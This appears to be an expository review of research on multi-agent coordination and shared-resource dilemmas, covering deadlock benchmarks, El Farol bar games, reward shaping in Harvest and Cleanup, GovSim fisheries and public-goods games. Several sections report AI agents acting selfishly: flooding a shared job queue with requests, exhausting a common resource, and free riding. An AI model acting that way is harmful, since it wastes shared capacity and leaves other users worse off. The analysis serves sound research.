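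The advice to predict the neighbours is the hardest of these successes to explain. *Theory of Scene* (2026) argues that predicting an identical agent only reproduces the predictor's own uncertainty, so agents that need to choose the same target can still choose different ones. It proposes deriving the division of labour from the scene instead. Gemini's advice may have worked because it also included a suggestion to wait if everyone was likely to grab at once, which is close to the random-delay solution.

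Both classical solutions eliminated deadlock in the 20 episodes played with each. Waiting now and then roughly halved the number of meals compared with three rounds of messages, while the odd-even rule produced the most meals of all. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. Hasan and BusiReddyGari call it resource ordering, but it actually breaks the symmetry by the philosophers' numbers.

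It also had the lowest fairness score of the conditions without frequent deadlock, and working through the rule by hand suggests why. Philosophers 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, and the benchmark gives a contested fork to the lower-numbered philosopher, so philosopher 1 never gets it. Philosopher 3 loses to philosopher 2 in the same way. Over 30 steps, philosopher 2 eats ten times, philosophers 0 and 4 eat six times each, and the other two never eat. These counts exactly reproduce the published throughput and fairness scores. Computer scientists call this starvation, and it can occur even when the deadlock rate is 0%. A simple fix would be to have neighbors take turns winning the fork they contest.

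### Waiting politely, and larger tables

Claude Opus 4.5 reached deadlock in 60% of episodes when the philosophers took turns, while random players never did. Taking turns should make the task easier, since each agent can see whether a fork is still free. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the result to a habit of choosing to wait, which was strong enough in Claude and Grok to cause deadlock, rather than to weaker reasoning. They suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably help. If they are right, these agents need the opposite remedy from agents that all grab forks at once.

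Surprisingly, larger tables deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% (interval 3.5% to 25.6%), Llama's fell from 76.7% to 16.7%, and random play never deadlocked. Three GPT-5.2 philosophers had deadlocked in 95% of earlier runs. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, so a single philosopher that hesitates or reaches for the fork on the other side can prevent it, and a larger table is more likely to include one.

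This effect is probably too small to account for Gemini's result. If each philosopher independently reaches right with probability $q$, all five do with probability $q^5$ and all ten with probability $q^{10}$. A deadlock rate of 90% with five philosophers would therefore fall only to 81% with ten. Even if the 90% builds up over ten separate chances in an episode, the same reasoning predicts deadlock in about 35% of episodes with ten philosophers. Gemini apparently behaved differently at the larger table, but the experiment doesn't show why.

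Each new philosopher brings a new fork, so forks are no scarcer at a table of ten than at a table of five. But one cart and one smelter would be scarcer for ten agents than for five, so the result also doesn't mean that adding agents relieves contention.

### Does the protocol decide, or the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether agents deadlock depends on the protocol, not the model. The Gemini results support only the claim about the protocol. The same model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when the agents could talk before acting, a difference far too large to be chance.

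The other half does not follow. Apart from table size, turn-taking and single messages, they tried these variations only on Gemini, which had the highest deadlock rate and so the most room to improve. Under the standard protocol, GPT-5.2 reached deadlock in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, and their intervals don't overlap. Taking turns also affected the models differently. It eliminated deadlock for Gemini and Llama, reduced Grok's rate, and had no effect on Claude's. Running all five models with three rounds of messages and with each of the special prompts would settle this, preferably with newer models as well, since successors have replaced all five.

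The conclusion is more convincing when software enforces the protocol. A program that refuses out-of-order claims prevents circular waiting whichever model is used, while a prompt that describes the order works only if the model follows it. But the program can't make a hesitant agent pick up a fork, so the model would still affect how much gets done.

### Three agents at a bar

Each philosopher needs particular forks, but the agents in the workshop can use any of the five benches. The standard model of the workshop's problem is the El Farol Bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. Everyone wants to go, but only if the bar isn't crowded, so a forecast that everyone believes turns out to be wrong. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that if all the guests use the same logic,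 either everyone comes or no one does.

Mori and Johnson had three or four language-model agents play this game with room for one or two. Each of their 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds. Agents could not exchange messages, but they saw recent attendance figures. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided whether to go by tossing a coin would do so in 31.25%.

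The coin toss is a demanding comparison, because the agents had a different goal. They gained a point for going when the bar had room and for staying at home when it was too full, and lost a point otherwise. Going therefore wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins only if all three go. If the others each go with probability $p$, the two choices pay equally when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

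which gives $p \approx 0.65$. Four independent agents that go this often overload the bar in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were thus about as bad as self-interested players with no way to coordinate, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

It is uncertain whether size caused the difference. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how they added randomness, and they give no intervals for the two rates. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, groups of cautious agents overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The optimists' high rate is unsurprising because their prompt told them to expect that the bar would not be too crowded.

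Mori and Johnson explain the overloads mainly by correlated reasoning, but the correlations they measured in these groups were close to zero. The agents could overload the bar just by going often. Three independent agents that each go 80% of the time would overload a one-person bar in 90% of rounds. However, the measure could have missed some similarity, because it treats an agent that always goes as uncorrelated with the others.

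The paper's subtitle also mentions "tribalism". Its three tribes are clusters that an algorithm found in statistics such as how often each agent went to the bar. The agents could not talk or identify one another, so they did not form groups in any ordinary sense. One of the clusters is also hard to reconcile with the main result. It takes at least three agents to overload a bar with room for two, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent in a group of four took part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model runs with four players in a cluster that averages 20.6%. Unless these figures come from different runs, they cannot both be right.

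*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes an earlier version of the game in which the agents could talk. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance among its 20 agents settled slightly above capacity. Sinishaw and colleagues also found that copies of one model can do better than the equilibrium baseline. In a congestion game between teams, two small open models scored about 0.5, halfway between that baseline and the best possible total.

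### When everyone reads the same signal

Giving agents more information can make congestion worse, because they may all react to it in the same way. If all ten agents learn that the workshop was full yesterday, all ten may stay away today, see that it was empty, and return together tomorrow.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in six games, including El Farol. They varied how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see. In the games where agents gained by acting alike or by learning from one another, more information generally helped or made no difference. In El Farol, it tended to lower the group's total payoff, although not at every step, because the agents avoided what they had seen others do, as in the yesterday-and-today example. These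 results come from one small model, and agents running on stronger models might recognise the pattern and correct for it.

Public forecasts pose the same risk. When agents of one model all received the same warning about crowding, they avoided the less-crowded road, while people took it (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 2026). Agents can also leave capacity idle despite shared evidence that it has increased (*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 2026).

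### Two million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They could have chosen almost any name, so they were contending for something that was not scarce. Putting each agent's number in the name would have prevented the clash.

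In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

An agent can get more places by asking more often. Suppose each free place goes to whichever agent asks next. If A asks 30 times a second and B asks once, A gets about 30 of every 31 places. B can get back to half by also asking 30 times a second, but the system then has to handle 60 requests a second instead of 2, and neither agent is better off than when both asked once a second. A queue that gives each job a numbered ticket would remove the incentive to ask repeatedly, because asking again would not move the job forward.

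The problem may have been less severe than the ratio of requests to jobs suggests. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, or how many agents took part. If the limit was close to 117, many requests were wasted but few jobs were lost. If the system could have handled thousands, the requests themselves probably kept jobs from getting through. Anthropic gives figures only for this run, which shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

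Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but cautions that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. This caution is supported by one of its experiments, in which agents each had to build something impressive. Although they could talk to one another, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects agents from different developers, with different histories, to vary more.

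## When restraint pays and when it does not: the commons dilemma

A shared pond, unlike a busy smelter, can be permanently used up. An agent that leaves fish in the pond risks losing them to another agent. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only under certain conditions, which a small example can make exact.

### Five agents and a pond

Suppose a pond holds 100 fish. Each month five agents catch what they want, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100. If each agent takes 10, they leave 50, which grow back to 100. The agents can repeat this indefinitely, and over twelve months each catches 120.

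Now suppose A takes 20 a month while the other four keep taking 10. Together they catch 60 and leave 40, which double to 80. The next month they catch 60 again and leave 20, which double to 40. In the third month they want 60 fish but find only 40. If they divide these in proportion to what each wanted, A gets about 13 and the others about 7 each. The pond is now empty, and A has caught

$$20 + 20 + 13.3 = 53.3$$

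Over twelve months A loses by this, since restraint would have earned it 120. But restraint earns only 10 a month, so it is worth 60 with six months left and 50 with five, and A gains by taking 20 if five or fewer months remain. An impatient agent can gain by taking 20 even in a pond that never closes, if its monthly discount factor is below about 0.77.

A's best choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose the other four each try to take all 100 fish in the first month. If A asks for only 10, it gets 10/410 of the pond, or about 2.4 fish, and never catches another. If it also asks for all 100, it gets 20.

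A thus has two reasons to overfish. When a few months are left and its partners hold back, it overfishes because they leave so much to take, which researchers call greed. When its partners strip the pond, it overfishes because they will take any fish it leaves, which is called fear. A credible promise from the others to hold back would remove the fear, but it would also give a greedy agent the chance to overfish.

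### The test for a social dilemma

The usual names for holding back and overusing are cooperating and defecting. In games like these, neither is a single move. Each is a policy that an agent follows over many steps, which is why researchers speak of sequential social dilemmas. The test for games with many players comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Their notation counts all cooperators in some places and only the other agents in others, so it is clearer to count only the others throughout. Let $C(k)$ be the return of an agent that cooperates when $k$ of the other $N-1$ agents also cooperate, and let $D(k)$ be its return if it defects instead. The game is a sequential social dilemma if all three of these conditions hold:

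1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
3. Defection pays, $D(k) > C(k)$, when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

$C(k)$ and $D(k)$ are the two curves of a Schelling diagram. For the twelve-month pond, with 20 a month as the defecting policy, they pass through these points:

| Others taking 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
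|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes 10, $C(k)$** | 12.2 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 26.7 | 120 |
| **Agent takes 20, $D(k)$** | 20.0 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 37.1 | 53.3 |

The first two conditions hold because 120 is more than 20 and more than 12.2. The defector's curve is higher at the left end, so there is fear, but the cooperator's curve is higher at the right end, so there is no greed. The group can settle with all five agents taking 10 or all five taking 20, since in either case no agent gains by switching alone.

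If only five months remain, one number in the table changes, from 120 to 50. The defector's curve is then higher everywhere, so there is greed as well as fear, and the group can settle only on overfishing. With one or two months left, the first condition fails and the dilemma disappears. Fish left after the last month are worthless, so five agents that take 20 each do at least as well as five that take 10 each.

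With two players, the test needs only four numbers. These payoffs for three classic games come from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*:

| Game | Both cooperate, $C(1)$ | Cooperate alone, $C(0)$ | Defect alone, $D(1)$ | Both defect, $D(0)$ | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
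| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both |

The two-player test had a further condition, $2C(1) > C(0) + D(1)$. It excludes games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The many-player version omits this condition.

A Schelling diagram compares only the two policies chosen for it, so it can hide a temptation. In the twelve-month pond, an agent could take 10 for nine months and 20 for the last three. It would earn $90 + 53.3 = 143.3$, more than the 120 from steady restraint, and the others would drop to 116.7. The table shows no greed because it doesn't include this policy. Leibo and colleagues (2017) note that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to set thresholds for what counts as cooperating and defecting.

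### How apples grow in Harvest and Cleanup

Most research on learning agents in these dilemmas uses two games played on a grid. In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and can gain in the short term by acting in ways that hurt the group later.

In Harvest, apples are a common-pool resource. Whether an eaten apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, the chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. The nonzero chances correspond to average waits of 20, 50 and 200 steps, in an episode of 1,000. When only two apples remain near a bare spot, eating one quadruples the average wait there. Eating the other stops regrowth at that spot unless an apple reappears nearby.

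Cleanup, spelt Clean Up in Melting Pot and SocialJax, is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level of waste none grow. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. Cleaning earns no reward, and the cleaner is away from the field while the others eat.

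For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues measured the two curves over 30 episodes by mixing agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own rewards. The curves for Harvest showed an incentive to defect out of fear. In the open map, a single defector severely cut the others' returns because it ate the last apple in patches that the others had spared. When the apples grew in two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to do comparable damage.

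In Clean Up, the incentive to defect was greed. At least three agents had to clean before apples grew, and once enough of them did, an agent earned more by staying in the field. Greed was also the main incentive to defect in Coop Mining, where agents need partners to mine gold but not iron, partly because cooperators neglected the iron and left it to the defector.

The two games also differ in how much a minority can do. A few cleaners can supply a whole group with apples, but a few careless harvesters can ruin an orchard even if the others hold back. Guo and colleagues report the same contrast among language models in OpenSocialJax, where one cooperative agent kept the river clean to its own disadvantage but could not save the orchard.

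### Better harvesters, smaller harvests

In the first experiments with learning agents in these games, from 2017 and 2018, the agents learned independently. Each had its own neural network, earned reward only for the apples it collected, and treated the other agents as part of the environment.

Perolat and colleagues first put one agent alone in a small orchard, where it learned to harvest almost optimally and leave enough apples for regrowth. In groups, agents began by moving at random and gradually learned to find apples, which stayed plentiful for about 900 episodes. Then the agents became so efficient that together they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

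The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. This happened because agents learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. In a separate experiment without this ability, agents frequently exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

Later experiments found the same early rise and fall. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a five-player Harvest game in which selfish agents did well at first and then depleted the apples earlier and earlier. On average, they collected their apples only a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas a steady harvest would have put the average at the halfway point. Hughes and colleagues found that independent learners failed in Cleanup as well as in Harvest.

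### Adding envy and guilt to the reward

Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward that the agents learned from. They used a formula that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain why people in economic experiments give up money for the sake of fairness. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, it learns from

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha E_i - \beta G_i$$

with

$$E_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i), \qquad G_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j)$$

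The first sum covers only the agents that earned more than agent $i$, and the second only those that earned less.

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, which is roughly envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for earning more, which is roughly guilt. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

In the first month at the pond, A catches 20 fish and each of the others catches 10. With $\beta = 0.05$, guilt lowers A's score by only 0.5, to 19.5. With $\alpha = 5$, envy lowers B's score by 12.5, to −2.5, so envy on its own makes restraint less attractive.

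Envy can help when agents are able to punish. Harvest and Cleanup give each agent a beam that costs 1 to use and fines its target 50. If B fines A, B has 9 fish and A has −30. B now envies only the three agents that still have 10, and it feels slight guilt towards A:

$$U_B = 9 - \frac{5}{4}(1+1+1) - \frac{0.05}{4}(39) \approx 4.8$$

B has given up a fish, but its score has risen from −2.5 to 4.8, so it learns to fine whoever pulls ahead. A learns that taking 20 leads to a fine.

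In the real games, agents eat their apples at different steps, so comparing them one step at a time would be mostly noise. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which old rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade. This gradual fading also explains how such a small $\beta$ can matter. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, an agent one apple ahead of everyone would lose $\beta$ at the first step, $0.95\beta$ at the next and so on, for a total of $20\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that total is 1, which equals the reward for the apple.

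Guilt helped in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning grows apples for others to eat, so it is the quickest way for an agent that is ahead to narrow the gap. Envy helped in Harvest but not in Cleanup. A single envious agent among five could get the others to harvest sustainably by fining them, while guilt helped only slightly in Harvest.

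When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. An ordinary learner has to connect an apple it eats now with a bare patch hundreds of steps later, but an agent that is penalized at once doesn't have to make that connection. The improvement in Harvest also came with fines that took away a large part of what the group gathered.

### Rewarding agents for influencing others

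Inequity aversion requires each agent to see what the others earn. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding agents for affecting what others do. An agent's reward becomes a weighted sum of its apples and its influence. In the basic version, the computer works out the influence of agent $k$ on agent $j$ in four steps:

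1. It takes the probabilities of $j$'s next actions, given what $k$ just did.
2. It works out what those probabilities would have been if $k$ had acted differently.
3. It averages over all the actions $k$ might have taken, weighted by how likely each was.
4. It rewards $k$ for the difference between the first result and the average.

In symbols, the influence reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\Big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

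where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose B walks to the orchard 90% of the time if A does and 10% of the time if A stays put, and A does each half the time. On average, B goes half the time, and A earns an influence reward of about 0.37 whichever it does. If B ignores A, the reward is zero.

The formula can help even though it has no term for cleaning or leaving apples, because agents tend to react to behaviour that gives them useful information. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when it was going to fetch an apple. When it set off, a partner that could not see the orchard could tell that apples had grown, and when it stood still, an agent at the river could tell that more cleaning was needed.

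Jaques and colleagues also tried two other versions. In one, agents earned the influence reward for messages. In the other, each agent learned to predict the others' reactions, so it could estimate its influence without access to their policies. The table gives the group's final reward in each game:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (figures from Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
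| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted reactions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish training in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The figures come from the best settings found for each method, with five runs each. The researchers also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent had failed to learn to eat, as Hughes and colleagues had done. Those runs scored very well because the orchard lasted longer with one fewer harvester. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn the influence reward by affecting others in uncooperative ways, such as by getting in their path.

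### How much reward to share

The simplest change to a reward is to pay agents for what others earn. In SocialJax (2025), Guo and colleagues tested how much of this a group needs. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns from

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The useful quantity is the ratio between what another agent's apple is worth to it and what its own is worth. A ratio of 0 is ordinary selfish training, and at 1 every apple counts equally. In the twelve-month pond, a ratio above about 0.53 would make taking 10 better than taking 20 whatever the others did. These are the average returns in five of the nine SocialJax worlds:

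| World | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

A ratio of 0.25 barely raised the return in the open orchard but nearly tripled it with two rooms. Guo and colleagues think restraint is harder to learn without walls to divide up the harvest. In Gift Refinement, agents pass each other tokens that become more valuable when given away, and the group did much worse with anything short of full sharing.

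In Clean Up, the most surprising case, agents that shared everything earned little more than half as much as agents with a ratio of 0.5. As in Craftax, full sharing makes it hard for agents to learn which of their own actions helped, and lets an agent live off the others' cleaning. The exact peak is uncertain because the standard deviations at 0.5 and 0.75 were 340 and 410, but even a ratio of 0.25 beat full sharing by 290, with much smaller deviations. Jaques and colleagues found a related problem in 2018. Training agents on a mixture of their own and the group's reward raised the group total in Cleanup, but in every solution that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing.

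Agents can also hold back too much. Another method in SocialJax penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the others' differs from a target. At the most altruistic setting, the target is to earn nothing while the others earn something. Agents trained this way in the open orchard earned 255, well below the 420 from full sharing, although they left more apples on the map (38 on average, compared with 24). Guo and colleagues explain that agents sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and if every agent does this, many apples stay on the trees.

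### A selfish learner among imitators

The other approach is to leave an agent's reward alone and change its partners. Eccles and colleagues trained a selfish agent, the innovator, alongside four imitators that were also learning. The imitators earned reward for apples too, but lost some if they treated others better or worse than the innovator did. To judge this, each imitator learned to estimate how much an action by the innovator raised or lowered the imitator's own future return. It added up these effects over the episode, giving older ones less weight, and tried to match the total with its own actions.

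In the pond example, retaliation can change a selfish agent's mind. Suppose A takes 20 fish in the first month, and the others also take 20 each from the second month on. Together the agents then want 100 fish, but only 80 are left, so each gets 16 and the pond is empty. A ends with 36 fish instead of 53.3, so it gains from overfishing only when three or fewer months remain, rather than five or fewer. Retaliating lowers the others' total catch only slightly, from 26.7 to 26 fish each.

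In Cleanup, the innovator learned to clean the river regularly, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, the group first went through the familiar collapse, then recovered as the imitators learned which behaviour was sustainable. Imitators again had to match how the innovator treated others during the episode. Those that copied only its general style did no better than selfish agents.

Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to clean and grouped several copies together without imitators. As the copies continued to learn, cleaning and returns quickly fell. The innovator had cleaned because its partners' responses made cleaning worthwhile, and it stopped without those responses. A developer who tests such an agent only among imitators could easily mistake it for a cooperative one.

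### What if the designer controls only some of the agents?

Nearly all these methods require someone to decide what the agents learn from. That is realistic if one company trains the whole group, but agents on a shared server may belong to different owners, who have no reason to make their own agents feel guilty. Hughes and colleagues say their guilty agents are quite exploitable, because Cleanup needed a whole group of them. Eccles and colleagues make the same criticism of training on a shared reward, since a selfish learner could benefit from the group's work without contributing.

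The objection is weaker against some methods than others. In Harvest, one envious agent in five was enough. The innovator's own reward never changed, although the designer did control its four partners. So a designer who controls only some of the agents can still achieve something, particularly by making selfishness less rewarding for the others.

In all these experiments, however, the selfish agents were trained in the same run, so they had thousands of episodes to learn that overharvesting brought fines or retaliation. An agent that joins fully trained may never learn this, and could empty the orchard before any fine or retaliation affects it. Envy also worked only because the game's designer had included a beam that fines its target 50 times what the shooter loses by firing it.

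Letting agents work out rewards and punishments for themselves would remove the need for a central designer, but it creates a new dilemma. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that groups that learned to reward and punish one another swung between cooperation and defection. Punishing reduced an agent's own reward, so agents did better by leaving it to others, and once too few punished, defection returned. Their remedy was to train agents that behave similarly to reward and punish in the same way, which again assumes control over how every agent learns.

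A more demanding test would be to train a group by one of these methods, stop its learning, and then add a selfish agent that keeps learning. If the newcomer still did best by holding back, the group's restraint would not depend on controlling every agent. The test should also let the newcomer discover policies the designer did not anticipate, such as holding back for nine months and overfishing in the last three.

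## How language-model agents treat a shared resource

Groups of language-model agents have often used up a shared resource, even though a language model can read in the rules, before its first move, that the resource won't grow back once it is gone. If the harness allows messages, the agents can also agree on a limit. The learning agents in Harvest, by contrast, needed thousands of episodes to learn that an orchard picked bare does not regrow.

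### Five copies and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of one model share a resource for twelve months. In the fishing scenario, the lake works like the pond in the previous section, but with 100 tons of fish instead of 100 fish, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends for good. The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of goods to make, with each pallet polluting 1% of a river.

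Each month, the agents choose their catches in private. The program carries out all five choices at once and announces who took what, and then the agents talk. Their first harvest therefore takes place before any discussion.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each five times per scenario. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. All these models are long out of date, but the follow-up experiments help explain later results.

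When the researchers removed the conversations, the four best models overused the resource by 22% more. When they could talk, the agents usually settled on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in one successful run the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

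The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. Groups given this prompt lasted four months longer on average. But the prompt also stated the safe amount, so the agents didn't have to calculate it. This may explain much of the improvement, because models asked to choose a harvest by themselves picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Giving some agents only the number and others only the question would separate the two effects.

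### Newer models, mixed teams and a house full of trash

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario, mostly with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months in every run. The fishery was already the easiest of the three scenarios in 2024, so this doesn't show that models had improved. Although GPT-4o's agents lasted the full year, they caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, because they left far more fish than they needed to.

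GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in the first month by catching 20 tons each. With the "everybody" sentence in the prompt, they lasted twelve months and caught exactly 120 tons each, the total from taking the stated safe amount every month. This result fits the arithmetic explanation better than the idea that the agents became more cooperative.

Curvo and colleagues then mixed the two models. The middle column below is calculated by assuming that each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10.

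| Team | Tons left after the first harvest | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 1.3 |

After that harvest, the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit, and in the first two teams the GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches. With one overuser, the lake was back at 80 tons by then, and the team could keep it there by taking 8 tons each. With four overusers, the lake was at 20 tons, and the team would have had to agree on 2 tons each to keep it there. Persuading a single overuser was not always enough. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent also reduced its catch, but the group lasted less than four months on average.

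Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the fishery as a shared house where trash piles up and the housemates have to remove it. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but the models did much better with the trash. Of the eleven models that played both, three lasted the full time in every run of the fishery, and eight did so in every run of the trash version. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also saw agents propose a rota for the trash, as housemates do for chores, but never for the fish.

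*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests a more recent variant with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Several of the eight are small. Each agent needs 7 fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover that. Five agents therefore need 35 fish from a lake that can supply 50. Yet the group finished twelve rounds without anyone starving in only 21 of 40 runs (52.5%), or 30 of 40 when the agents could also pass binding laws.

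The 52.5% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3% from two years earlier, because the rules and the definition of success differ. In 29 of the 40 runs without laws, at least one agent was still fishing at the end, which is closer to GovSim's original measure. But starvation makes this easier to achieve, because starved agents no longer fish. When Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink until the supply over the whole game only just met the agents' needs, 2 of 40 groups avoided starvation, with or without laws.

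### Does reasoning make models less generous?

An agent cooperates in a fishery by taking less, and in a public-goods game by giving something up. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, only one of which let members pay afterwards to reward or punish each other. The agents could not exchange messages, and the program reshuffled their names every round, so none could build a reputation.

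Before any rewards or punishments, an agent that contributes $c_i$ tokens in a group of $N$ earns

$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

Each agent earns 32 if all seven join the same group and contribute everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. But an agent gets back only $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ of each token it contributes, so one free rider among six full contributors earns 47.4 while the others earn 27.4.

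The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. They compared four conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% |
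| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

One o1-mini agent first joined the group that allowed punishment and contributed 10 tokens. Other members punished it so heavily that it lost almost 11 tokens that round. It then moved to the other group and contributed nothing, explaining that this maximised its own payoff. Its free riding was thus partly a response to the punishment.

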